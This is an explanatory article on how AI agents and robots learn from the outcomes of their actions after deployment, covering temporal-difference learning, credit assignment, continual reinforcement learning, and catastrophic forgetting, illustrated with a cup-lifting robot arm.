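# How AI agents and robots learn from the results of their own actions after deployment

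## How an agent learns from what its actions bring about

Developers usually train an AI system before putting it to use, and the system stops learning once it is in use. A robot trained this way can drop the same parcel every morning until its developers retrain it. Some systems keep learning while in use, changing their behaviour in response to the successes, failures and corrections that follow their actions. Most of the theory behind these systems belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with finding good courses of action by trying actions and observing the results.

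### Agent, policy, reward and value

When a robot arm has to lift a cup from a table onto a shelf, the agent is whatever makes the decisions, here the control software. The environment is everything those decisions affect, including the table, the cup and the arm itself. At each step the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state (camera images and joint angles, for instance), and picks an action, such as closing the gripper. The policy is the rule it uses to pick. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, a survey by Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), defines a policy as a set of probabilities over the available actions, given the current state and what came before. In modern systems a neural network usually computes those probabilities, and learning means adjusting the network's weights.

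After each action the agent receives a reward, a single number. Suppose the designers of the arm give 1 when the cup stands on the shelf and 0 at every other step, including the step on which the cup falls. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a cup that reaches the shelf three steps from now contributes 0.81, so quick attempts score better than slow ones. A task with no natural end needs a γ below 1, because otherwise the sum could grow without limit. Gazi and colleagues call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, which is about 100 steps for γ = 0.99. The cup task ends after a few steps, so γ can stay at 1, which makes the return 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

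An agent learns the return only when the attempt is over, so it needs a prediction to choose well before then. The value function V(s) estimates the return that will follow from state s under the current policy. In the cup task, V(s) is the estimated chance of success, so a value of 0.6 means that about six in ten attempts from that state should succeed. Reward and value can differ for long stretches. Closing the gripper earns a reward of 0 whether the grip is good or bad, but a good grip leads to a state with a higher value.

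The last of the basic quantities, the advantage, measures how much better an action is than what the policy achieves on average in the same state. Suppose the arm, hovering over the cup, reaches for the handle one time in three and for the rim two times in three. If handle grips succeed 80% of the time and rim grips 50%, the value of hovering there is ⅓ × 0.8 + ⅔ × 0.5 = 0.6. Reaching for the handle then has an advantage of +0.2, and reaching for the rim has an advantage of −0.1. These numbers depend on the current policy. If the arm learns to reach for the handle every time, the value rises to 0.8 and the handle's advantage falls to zero.

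### "The cup fell" and "grip 2 cm lower"

An outcome signal is information on how well an action or attempt turned out. If a robot drops a cup, the signal might be "the cup fell" or a reward of 0. Neither shows whether the robot gripped the cup too high, held it too loosely or lifted it too fast. A correction, such as "grip 2 cm lower", shows what the robot should have done instead.

An outcome signal concerns only the action the agent took, so the agent has to try other actions to find out whether any of them is better. Researchers call this exploration, and without it an agent can settle on a worse action. In a standard simulated test of 2,000 random problems with ten actions each, a learner that always chose the action with the best record so far found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its first samples of the best action gave poor results and it never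 tried that action again. A correction spares the agent this search, but it has to come from a person or system that knows the right answer. Outcome signals don't require such a teacher, and an agent that learns from them can become more skilled than any teacher available.

Software agents receive both kinds. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train agents built on language models from whatever follows each action, such as a user's reply, an error message or a test result. A second model, acting as judge, rates the action several times as good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0), and the majority vote becomes the score. If the reply contains a usable correction, such as "You should have checked the file first", the judge also condenses it into a short hint. The system then adds the hint to the original prompt and computes how likely the same agent model would have been to produce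 each word of its original answer with the hint in view. The change in probability indicates whether each word should become more or less likely, while the score is a single number for the whole turn. Wang and colleagues train on both signals together because some scored turns yield no hint, as when a user replies "Thanks, looks good".

On a physical robot, corrections often come from a person who takes the controls. *π*0.6* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes how this works in training a vision-language-action model, a large model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The current version of the model controls the robot while an operator watches. When the robot makes a mistake, the operator takes over by remote control and recovers from it, and the recorded movements become training examples of what to do in that situation.

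Recordings of takeovers give the policy examples of recovering from situations it gets itself into, which ordinary demonstrations mostly lack. A person demonstrating the cup task rarely gets the gripper stuck against the handle, so a policy trained on demonstrations has few examples of getting it unstuck. When the policy makes a small mistake, it ends up in a situation slightly unlike its training data, where a bigger mistake is more likely, and the errors compound. However, the operator has to take over at the right moment and then make the right correction. Physical Intelligence finds that this works well for large errors and less well for the fine details that make a robot fast and dependable.

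Training a robot on recordings of its own work achieves nothing without an outcome signal or a correction. The cup arm's log contains one handle grip for every two rim grips, and a policy trained to copy the log will reproduce that ratio and still succeed 60% of the time. If the policy copies only the successful attempts, 44% of which are handle grips, it will use the handle more often and succeed about 63% of the time. This improvement comes entirely from labeling each attempt as a success or failure. Discarding every failed attempt is crude, though, because a failed attempt may contain several good movements and one bad one. Physical Intelligence keeps all the data and marks each action with its estimated advantage, so the policy can later be instructed to produce high-advantage actions.

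Researchers who study human movement similarly distinguish between error-based and reward-based learning. *Reach adaption to a visuomotor gain with terminal error feedback* describes experiments in which people move a cursor to a target after the experimenter has altered how the cursor follows the hand. In the error-based version, participants see the cursor, so they know how far and in which direction they missed. In the reward-based version, the cursor stays hidden and they learn only whether they hit the target. Izawa and Shadmehr (2011), in *Learning from Sensory and Reward Prediction Errors during Motor Adaptation*, found that people with good sensory feedback adapted almost exclusively through the sensory error. The parallel with robots is loose, because a visible miss shows where the hand ended up, but the brain still has to work out which muscle command would have been better.

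### Learning from a change in the prediction

A value of 0.6 has to come from experience. One way is to wait until the attempt ends and then move the estimate towards the return. Temporal-difference learning starts sooner. It compares the prediction at one step with the prediction at the next:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state before the action, s′ the state after it and r the reward in between. The result δ is the temporal-difference error, the gap between what the agent predicted and what it predicts one step later, counting any reward received on the way. The agent then adjusts the old estimate by a fraction α of the error, the step size:

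V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Suppose the arm has closed its gripper on the cup and V(s) = 0.6. It starts to lift, the cup tilts between the fingers, and the new state has a value of only 0.2. There is no reward yet, so r = 0. With γ = 1 and a step size of 0.1:

δ = 0 + 1 × 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4

V(s) ← 0.6 + 0.1 × (−0.4) = 0.56

The estimate for that grip has already dropped, although the cup has not fallen and may never fall. Because the step size is small, one unlucky slip does not outweigh the evidence from many earlier attempts.

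If the cup does fall, the attempt ends with a reward of 0 and no future rewards. The error for the tilting state is then 0 + 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, and the state's value drops from 0.2 to 0.18. The two errors add up to −0.6, which is the final return of 0 minus the original prediction of 0.6. Temporal-difference learning divides the total error among the steps at which the prediction changed.

Temporal-difference learning often makes better use of scarce data than waiting for the end of each attempt. For example, the arm might have held the cup by the handle eight times and succeeded six times. It reached the handle from the left only once, and that attempt failed. Averaging complete returns therefore gives the approach from the left a value of 0. But the approach led to a grip that succeeded three times in four, so temporal-difference learning, run repeatedly over the same eight attempts, gives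 it 0.75, which most people would consider the better estimate.

Because the agent updates one estimate using another, an error in V(s′) carries over into V(s). Mathematicians have proved that the estimates converge to the correct values if the policy is fixed, the values are stored in a table, and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. There is no such general guarantee for large neural networks, and single-step updates to them can be unstable. If the step size never shrinks to zero, the estimates keep fluctuating with recent outcomes, which is a drawback in an unchanging environment but useful in one that changes.

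The same error can train the policy. If the value estimates are accurate, the average δ after an action equals that action's advantage, so the agent can make an action more likely after a positive error and less likely after a negative one. This is called an actor–critic method, with the policy as the actor and the value function as the critic. A single δ is a noisy estimate of the advantage, since even a good grip sometimes slips.

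### Blame for earlier steps

A failure often appears later than the mistake that caused it. In an example from Physical Intelligence, a robot picks up an espresso machine's portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee, at a bad angle, and because of that grasp it later cannot fit the portafilter into the machine. Working out which actions led to a good or bad outcome is called the credit assignment problem.

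Temporal-difference learning passes blame back to earlier states slowly, one step per attempt. Suppose the state just before the gripper closed, when the open hand was next to the cup, also had a value of 0.6. The slip lowered the value of the closed grip to 0.56 but left the earlier state's value unchanged. That value changes only on the next attempt, when the arm again moves from the open hand to the closed grip. The error is then 0.56 − 0.6 = −0.04, which lowers the earlier value by 0.004, to 0.596.

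An eligibility trace, a short-term record of how recently the agent visited each state, speeds this up. When the agent visits a state, it adds 1 to that state's trace, and at every step it multiplies all traces by γλ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Each error then changes the value of every recent state in proportion to its trace. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the closed grip has a trace of 1 when the cup tilts, and the open hand before it has a trace of 0.5. The error of −0.4 lowers the closed grip's value by 0.04, to 0.56 as before, and also lowers the open hand's value by 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02, to 0.58. A state one step further back would lose 0.01. Setting λ to 0 restores the one-step method, and setting it to 1 comes close to waiting for the full return. In a neural network, the traces belong to the weights instead of the states and record which weights contributed to recent predictions.

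Traces adjust recent actions more, whether or not those actions caused the outcome. With λ = 0.9, a bad grasp thirty steps before the failure receives about 4% of the adjustment, and the harmless arm movement right after it receives slightly more. The agent needs repeated attempts to correct this, because harmless movements also precede many successes, while bad grasps mostly precede failures. When outcomes arrive very late, designers often add earlier signals, which help only to the extent that they track the real goal. Gazi and colleagues describe health programmes whose real goal, such as a patient's heart health after six months, arrives too late to guide daily decisions, so researchers build a substitute reward from nearer outcomes with a causal link to the goal. Wang and colleagues score the individual steps of long software tasks for much the same reason.

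### Where the experience comes from

Learning methods also differ in when they learn and from whose behaviour. Gazi and colleagues use "online" for learning while the agent is acting in its deployment, and "offline" for learning from data the agent has already collected, typically between deployments. For example, a robot arm that handles cups could learn online by adjusting itself after each cup, or offline by keeping the same policy all week until its engineers train a new version from the logs at the weekend. The two can overlap, since engineers can analyse last month's data offline while the agent continues to learn online.

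Data are on-policy if the policy the agent is now improving produced them, and off-policy if they came from another one, such as an older version, a human operator or a conventional control program. Returns depend on the policy that produced the data. If last month's arm reached for the handle a third of the time and today's does so two thirds of the time, last month's average success rate understates how well today's arm will do. One remedy, importance sampling, weights each old attempt by how much more or less likely it is under the new policy, so the old handle grips count double and the old rim grips count half. These weights multiply over long sequences of actions and can become extreme, which often makes off-policy learning noisier and slower to settle. Its advantage is that the agent can learn from data produced by nearly any policy.

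Many online learners are off-policy because they use a replay buffer, a store of past experience that the learner reuses. Each entry holds a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. DQN, a DeepMind program that learned Atari video games from screen images, made the technique famous in 2015. After every action, it saved the new entry, then drew a random batch of old ones and updated its network on those. This let it use one experience in many updates, and the random order kept the network from training on long runs of nearly identical images. *Taylor TD-learning* (2023) points out that the entries in a buffer often come from all the policies the agent has ever had. The learning method therefore has to work with off-policy data. Methods commonly do this by taking the state, action and reward from the buffer but evaluating the next state with the action the current policy would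 choose.

In streaming learning, an agent has no buffer. It updates from each experience once, as it arrives, and then discards it. This takes little memory and keeps the data fresh, but the agent can't reuse past experiences or shuffle their order.

### Train, then fix

In most of reinforcement learning's famous successes, the agent had stopped learning before it was put to use. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this practice train-then-fix, in which developers train a policy, freeze it, and use it unchanged until its performance drops enough to require retraining. According to the paper, most reinforcement learning systems in real-world use still work this way.

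TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed in the early 1990s, is an early example of a program that learned from the results of its own actions. Its network estimated the chance of winning from any position. In training, the program played both sides of some 300,000 games and received a reward only for a win. It updated its weights after every move by temporal-difference learning with eligibility traces, without a replay buffer. The first version had almost no built-in backgammon knowledge but matched the best earlier programs, and later versions came near the level of the world's strongest players. Tesauro froze the program for competition, so it learned nothing from its matches against human experts.

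DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, followed the same order on a larger scale. DeepMind first trained a network to imitate nearly 30 million moves by human experts. It then improved a copy by reinforcement learning in games against earlier versions of itself. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games, a good indication of how much learning from results can add to imitation. DeepMind also trained another network on 30 million positions to estimate which player would win. During live play, AlphaGo searched through possible continuations before each move, which let it respond to its opponent, but the search affected only its choice of move, and the networks' weights stayed fixed.

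Freezing these programs did little harm, because the rules of backgammon and Go are the same in a tournament as in practice, and a computer can play millions of practice games. Gazi and colleagues give a similar explanation for the later success of an agent that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo with a policy trained entirely in simulation. They say the simulator was faithful and the core of the task did not change between races. A frozen policy is also easier to test. Behdin and colleagues accept that a frozen policy is enough for some tasks, and cite a checkers program that has provably solved its game. But when a system keeps receiving outcome signals in a world too complex to master beforehand, they recommend a continual learner, an agent that never settles on a final policy.

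The cup arm is closer to that second group. If its rubber fingertips wear smooth or somebody buys taller cups, a frozen policy still grips at the height that worked in the laboratory, and the arm does not use the outcome signal from each cup it drops.

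## When an agent should never stop learning

Suppose the cup arm has made 1,000 handle grips, and 80% of them succeeded. The kitchen then buys cups with smaller handles, and only 20% of handle grips succeed after that. If the arm keeps a plain average of all its results, then 100 grips later it will have about 820 successes in 1,100 attempts, and it will still estimate a success rate of about 74.5%. Rim grips succeed 50% of the time with both kinds of cup, so the arm ought to switch to them, but its average for handle grips does not fall to 50% until 1,000 grips after the change.

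The average reacts slowly because its step size shrinks. The nth result moves it by 1/n of the gap between that result and the old estimate, so the 1,001st result hardly counts. With a fixed step size of 0.05, every result moves the estimate by 5% of the gap, however many came before. On average, the distance to the new success rate then shrinks by 5% with each grip, and after 100 grips the estimate is:

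0.2 + 0.6 × 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.204

An arm using this estimate would prefer the rim after about 14 grips. Researchers say the plain average converges, meaning it settles on one number, and the fixed-step estimate tracks, meaning it follows recent results. When the success rate stays at 0.8, though, the fixed-step estimate is typically off by about 0.06, while an average of 1,000 results is typically off by about 0.01.

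### Problems in which the best agents keep learning

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) calls a reinforcement learning problem continual if the best agents never stop learning. To make this exact, the paper describes an agent as a set of policies and a learning rule that picks one of them after every new experience. For a neural network, the set might contain every possible setting of the weights, and the learning rule might be gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce an error.

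An agent has stopped learning if, from some moment on, it always behaves like the same policy in the set. A continual learner never reaches that moment, whatever happens to it. A problem is continual if all the best agents are continual learners, which means that no single policy in the set is optimal. Behdin and colleagues illustrate this with a network of 64 weights. If its step size shrinks to zero, the weights settle on fixed values and the network stops learning. If another procedure keeps adjusting the step size and never lets it reach zero, the network is a continual learner.

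Abel and colleagues compared an agent that keeps learning with one that gradually stops, using a grid world with ten versions, each with its own walls and rewards. At every step the world had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing to another version, and the agent could see its position but not which version it was in. Both agents used Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that estimates the value of each action in each state. Over 250 runs, the agent with a fixed step size of 0.1 earned more reward on average than the one whose step size shrank to zero. The researchers call this unsurprising, since they built the world so that no fixed policy could stay optimal.

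Whether a problem is continual depends on which policies the agent can use. Suppose two suppliers deliver cups to a robot arm in alternating runs of several thousand. Handle grips succeed 80% of the time with one supplier's cups and 20% with the other's, while rim grips succeed 50% of the time with both. The camera image shows the supplier's logo, but the arm's policy can only specify one preferred grip, so it can't use the logo. If the arm always uses the same grip, it succeeds half the time, whichever grip it is. If it instead tracks recent results and tries the grip that currently looks worse on a tenth of its attempts, it succeeds about 62% of the time. The problem is continual for this arm because it does better by continuing to learn. A slightly larger policy could read the logo and choose the grip to match. An arm that found this policy could stop learning and still succeed 65% of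 the time.

The label depends on what counts as a single policy, so it can change while the arm behaves the same way. If "use whichever grip has worked better lately" is one policy, then the tracking arm has had the same policy all along. Abel and colleagues prove that, in all but one special case, choosing a different set of policies can turn a continual problem into an ordinary one. They argue that any definition of learning probably needs such a reference point, and that designers can't choose the set freely because memory and computing power limit the networks they can build. This defence is reasonable, but it means that calling a problem continual requires saying what kind of agent has to solve it.

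Which agent is best also depends on the available learning rules, because "best" means best among the agents the designers can build. If every available rule would ruin the arm's grip after a month of updates, the best arm is one that stops learning before then.

People who work on language-model agents often use a looser definition, under which an agent is a continual learner if its weights, stored notes, tools or the program around the model receive persistent updates during deployment. This is easier to check in a real product because nobody has to identify the best possible agent or work out what happens in the limit. It also includes very modest learners, such as an assistant that saves one note about its user's time zone. The formal definition can include agents that don't learn from results at all. An arm that used the handle on even days and the rim on odd days would never settle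 on either grip, so it would count as a continual learner even though no result ever influenced it. A useful test for deployed systems has to check whether experience keeps changing the agent's behaviour in a lasting way.

### One long history

Standard reinforcement learning theory describes the world as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, under unchanging rules. Researchers usually also assume that the agent can start again or return to earlier states. Under these assumptions there is a fixed best policy, and learning can end when the agent finds it. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) argue that such assumptions hinder the study of agents that keep learning.

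They propose using a history process instead. A history h is the full sequence of actions and observations so far, and the environment is a function of that history and the next action:

e(h, a) → probabilities of the next observation

For the cup arm, the chance that a grip will hold may depend on thousands of earlier grips that wore down its fingertips. A history only gets longer, so the arm never faces the same one twice. After history h, it is in effect in a new environment:

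eₕ(h′, a) = e(h·h′, a)

Here h·h′ means h followed by the later events h′. No agent can keep its whole history, so "state" now means the agent's summary of that history, such as the last few camera images and some stored numbers.

Without restarts, researchers can't measure an agent by its average return over repeated attempts from the same starting point. Bowling and Elelimy instead compare the agent's expected return from each situation it reached with the expected return of a fixed alternative policy from the same situation. The average difference is the agent's regret. An arm that kept using the handle after the cups changed would have a regret of 0.3 successes per cup compared with the rim policy. They argue that, without further assumptions about the environment, an agent can bring its regret towards zero against every fixed policy only if it keeps learning.

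This measure of regret can show that an agent is adapting badly, but it can't rank two agents, because each agent's actions shape its own history. A robot arm that ruined its fingertips in the first week and then coped well with the damage could still have low regret.

### A world bigger than the agent

The main reason to expect that an agent will never finish learning is the big world hypothesis of Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton (2024). It holds that in many decision problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment", as quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Such an agent could not represent the best policy even with unlimited data, according to a summary of an earlier talk by Javed from the Canadian research institute Amii (2023). In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton argues that the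 world must be far more complex than any one agent because it contains many other agents. Bigger computers don't obviously help, because they also make the world more complex.

*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) likewise starts from an agent too small to store everything it could learn about the world. To such an agent, an unchanging world can seem to change. The two suppliers above may alternate on the same schedule for ever, but if the arm ignores the logo, its handle grips will seem to stop working without warning. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) showed that tracking can beat every converging algorithm even on a problem whose rules never change. It demonstrated this on a small artificial problem and then showed the same advantage in computer Go. A small agent does better by fitting its limited policy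 to the part of the world it is in now and refitting the policy when it moves on.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, offer a formal version. They model the agent as a small program running inside a much larger computation, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent occupies a finite part of the grid, so some behaviours will always be too complex for it, however large its designers make it. The researchers then give the agent an unusual goal, which they call interactivity:

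interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

K(future) is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour, and K(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that produces it given the agent's past behaviour as input. An agent scores well if its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past behaviour.

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent pursuing a computable version of this goal does worse if it stops learning. However, that version measures how much better a learning predictor does than a frozen copy of itself, so an agent that freezes its predictor scores zero by definition. The proof therefore has little bearing on a robot arm whose only goal is to lift cups. In their experiment, a purely linear deep network kept its score up but one with standard nonlinear units did not, which suggests that an agent can need to keep learning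 without being able to.

### The argument for deployed systems

Behdin and colleagues apply these ideas to systems in everyday use. Their argument has three premises:

1. The world exceeds the agent's capacity, or the time and computing power available to it, so it cannot reach an optimal policy.
2. A trustworthy outcome signal remains available after deployment.
3. Learning from that signal gives better results than ignoring it.

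Some researchers conclude that in some deployments, the best agents never stop learning. Coding assistants are an example, since their makers can record which suggestions programmers accept.

The paper lists four sources of change after deployment. An agent's own actions change its world, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes or a ride-sharing service such as Lyft moves a driver across town. The environment also changes for outside reasons, including seasons, new regulations and ageing hardware. Goals change when the owners of a system revise its priorities or safety limits. Finally, an agent meets situations that were absent from its training, including rare disasters that it may treat as impossible because it has never met one. When goals change, outcome signals help only if somebody updates them. If the owners of the cup arm decide that it should also work quietly, a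 label that records only whether the cup reached the shelf won't teach it to.

Behdin and colleagues built a simulation called Rusting Pendulum to show how freezing a policy hurts performance. The agent has to swing a hinged rod upright by choosing one of seven levels of torque, and it gets more reward the more upright and steady the rod is. Friction in the hinge grows roughly with the square of time, and the agent can't observe it directly. The agent learns by a temporal-difference method with eligibility traces and a fixed step size of 0.1, in a single run of 250,000 steps without restarts. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers copied its policy and ran the copy without further learning.

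The later copies did as well as the agent that kept learning on an ordinary pendulum. On the rusting pendulum, the copies got worse as friction rose because they had never learned the stronger torques they now needed. The learning agent stayed close to the best possible performance. The pattern appeared across 30 runs.

The experiment isolates the effect of freezing, but its conditions favour the learner. The learner gets an accurate reward at every step, the friction grows gradually, and a failed swing breaks nothing. These three conditions are harder to meet outside the simulation. The researchers also compared the learner only with copies that nobody retrained, and not with a policy trained in advance on many levels of friction.

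### Broad training as an alternative

The first premise fails if training can prepare an agent for nearly everything it will meet. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024). One argument for the platonic representation hypothesis is that as large models learn more tasks, fewer solutions fit all of them, which pushes the models towards the same picture of reality. If this is right, an agent trained broadly enough should work in the real world without further learning.

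Robotics research gives this view some support. Behdin and colleagues cite work that cut the number of real-world samples needed to learn grasping from 580,000 to 5,000 by making better use of simulation. They reply that broad training gives an agent a good start but can't take it beyond the conditions it trained on. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Javed answers a similar point about self-driving cars trained mostly in simulation. He says engineers must repeatedly compare the simulator with real roads and correct it, so people are doing the learning that the agent could do for itself.

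Broad training teaches general facts better than local ones. It can teach a policy how worn rubber behaves, but not how worn a particular robot arm's fingertips currently are. The policy has to learn that from recent experience, though its weights may not need to change. For example, a pendulum policy that has a memory and was trained on many levels of friction might infer the current level from how the rod responds and adjust its torque.

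### Missing and misleading outcome signals

Behdin and colleagues concede that the second premise often fails. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. In the factory, sensors can check every result, but in a home the robot gets only sporadic feedback. An agent that gets no reward at all has nothing to learn from. If the reward comes late, the agent may still learn from changes in its value estimates in the meantime. If it observes only some outcomes, it can train a model to predict the missing rewards, but the known guarantees for such methods rely on Markov assumptions that a history process doesn't require.

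Learning from a corrupted signal can be worse than not learning. Suppose a camera judges whether each cup reached the shelf, but the arm blocks its view after a handle grip, so it misses half of those successes. Handle grips still succeed 80% of the time but appear to succeed only 40% of the time, less than the 50% for rim grips. An arm that learns from this signal will switch to the rim and deliver fewer cups, while an arm that has stopped learning will keep using the handle and succeed 80% of the time. Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to signals that can be trusted, so designers still have to check whether theirs can be.

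### Scheduled retraining and the price of tracking

Even with a good signal, the third premise does not follow from the other two. If no fixed policy is optimal, some agent that keeps adapting could do better, but the learning method in use may not produce that agent.

Tracking also lowers the arm's success rate, because the arm has to keep testing the grip that currently seems worse. While handle grips succeed 80% of the time, spending a tenth of its attempts on the rim reduces its success rate to 77%. When handle grips succeed only 20% of the time, the tracking arm switches to the rim and achieves 47%, while a frozen arm stays at 20%. Ignoring the cups lost while it detects each change, the tracking arm delivers more cups overall only if the bad conditions last more than a tenth of the time.

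Scheduled retraining is the more practical alternative. If wear lowers the arm's success rate by one percentage point a week and engineers restore it every four weeks, the rate averages two points below its restored level, which may be cheaper than building a system that updates itself. The same schedule would be almost useless if the cups changed every day. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is a learning rule, and that it can count as continual learning if the system decides when to do it. They object to waiting for people to notice a decline and choose the remedy. This is a narrower claim than saying that a retrained system does not adapt, and Rusting Pendulum does not test it.

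People can also make changes that an automatic learner cannot. Gazi and colleagues describe health apps that learn online while patients use them. Researchers then analyse the data and revise the algorithm for the next deployment. Phones and sensors change within a few years, and so do the variables that describe a patient. An agent can adjust how it uses its existing inputs, but a person usually has to connect new ones.

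### Four hard cases

The solved checkers engine that Behdin and colleagues cite seems the easiest case for a fixed policy if the engine only has to avoid losing. Perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, so the engine has nothing left to learn for that goal. If it has to win as often as possible against particular people, it could still learn which of several equally safe moves those people tend to answer badly.

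Even a robot arm that repeats one movement all day may need to keep learning, because its joints wear and its accuracy drifts. If its policy cannot detect the wear, the arm needs to keep learning for as long as the wear continues. A fixed policy may be enough if sensors measure the wear and the policy has trained across the whole range. Abel and colleagues define learning over an endless future, so their definition strictly applies only to an idealised arm that runs forever.

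A language model with frozen weights can still change its behaviour when earlier results remain in its context, the text it works from. Whether this is learning under Abel and colleagues' definition depends on what counts as a policy. If a policy is one setting of the weights, the model has settled on one and is no longer learning, but if each combination of weights and context is a separate policy, it may still be searching. Under the looser definition, the change counts if it persists, for instance in saved notes, but not if the context is wiped after each task. *Workshop on Towards Test-Time Continual Learning Agents* (2026), from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, does not accept prompting, retrieval or memory as "genuine internal learning". Javed also requires the weights to change. Behdin and colleagues are more open to learning in context, but say nobody yet knows whether a context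 of limited length can support enough exploration and credit assignment.

The last case is a model that engineers retrain every few hours on records of its use, as the code-editor company Cursor does. Each version is frozen while it runs, so the model alone is not a continual learner, but the model together with its retraining process can be. Behdin and colleagues count Cursor's system as continual learning, as does Javed, whereas the NeurIPS workshop's definition excludes repeated large-scale retraining. Javed considers the method inefficient because one shared model has to learn from everybody's data at once. But he says updating a whole network on a single example with today's standard methods damages what it had already learned, which is why Cursor collects large batches from many users first.

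## Forgetting old skills and losing the ability to learn new ones

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on new data. Cursor's large batches help to avoid this kind of damage. Long training can also cause plasticity loss, a decline in the network's ability to learn anything new. A system that keeps learning in deployment can have both problems.

To measure forgetting, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, test a model on a set of other tasks before and after it learns a new one:

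forgetting = average over the other tasks of (accuracy before − accuracy after)

Plasticity loss, unlike forgetting, shows up in performance on the new task. To test for it, researchers can train the old network and a freshly initialised one on the same data from that task. If the old network does worse, it has lost plasticity.

Either failure can occur without the other. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels they had shuffled in a fixed pattern, then switched to a second pattern. With ordinary training, the network learned the second task but forgot the first. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, found that a network can become worse at learning without forgetting. They trained a network to recognise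 100 kinds of image, adding five at a time, and kept training it on all the earlier kinds to prevent forgetting. By the end, its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch on all 100.

### How training on glasses spoils the grip on mugs

Suppose the cup arm calculates how high to grip, in centimetres, from two weights:

height = a·x₁ + b·x₂

Suppose a robot arm predicts the correct grip width in centimetres as ax₁ + bx₂, where x₁ is 1 for every vessel and x₂ is 1 for glasses and 0 for mugs. The arm first trains on mugs, which it should grip at 6 cm, and ends up with a = 6 and b = 0. It then trains only on tall glasses, which it should grip at 10 cm. It first predicts 6 cm, which is 4 cm too low. Both inputs are 1 for a glass, so gradient descent raises both weights by the same amount, to a = 8 and b = 2. The arm now grips glasses correctly at 10 cm, but it grips mugs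 at 8 cm, although none of the new data included mugs.

The setting a = 6 and b = 4 would have suited both. But any two weights that add up to 10 fit the glasses equally well, so nothing in the new data leads gradient descent to that pair. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that large networks have so many weights that a good solution to the new task probably lies close to the solution for the old one. The remedies for forgetting steer training towards that nearby solution in different ways.

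### Replaying old data

If the arm trains on mugs and glasses together, only a = 6 and b = 4 fit all the data. Replay trains on old and new tasks together by mixing stored examples of the old tasks into the new training. It works well, but Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out that the stored data grows with the number of tasks. The original training data may also be private or too large to keep.

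In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate examples of earlier tasks instead of storing the original data. They trained a small model on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed. In another run, they froze a copy of the model before each new task, used it to generate examples of the earlier tasks, and added these to the training data, which eliminated the forgetting.

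The method also worked on a Llama model with about a billion parameters learning to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The model produced passages much like its original training data, such as the start of a medical trial report or some Python code, when given only the marker that opens a text. The researchers penalised changes in its predictions on these passages, and its scores on science and general knowledge tests hardly fell.

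Replay can't help a network that has no room for the new skill. If the arm had only the weight a, no single value would suit both mugs and glasses. Marek and colleagues found a similar limit in a model with 6 million parameters that had trained on 17,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. It could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, while a model that had trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without losing English. Developers often train small models heavily to reduce running costs, so the models that fit most easily on a robot may be among the hardest to update.

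### Protecting the important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, needs no old data while the network learns the new task. It adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered to the old one:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

L_B is the error on the new task B. θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*_A,ᵢ is its value at the end of the old task A. λ sets how much the old task counts, and Fᵢ is the importance of weight i to task A. To estimate Fᵢ, researchers calculate how much the log-probability of the network's answers changes with that weight, square the result and average it over a sample of old data. In the image tests of *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), 200 examples were enough.

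The penalty pulls each weight toward its old value, and pulls harder on the important ones. Changing a affects how the arm grips mugs, but changing b doesn't, so b has zero importance. The penalty therefore holds a at 6 while training raises b to 4, and both grips are right.

Springs of equal stiffness would not work. If the error is the squared distance from the right height, and the penalty is twice the squared change in each weight, training settles at a = 7 and b = 1. The arm then grips glasses at 8 cm and mugs at 7 cm, which are both wrong. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same effect with the shuffled digits. An equal penalty on all weights reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly. Elastic weight consolidation reduced forgetting and still let the network learn the second task.

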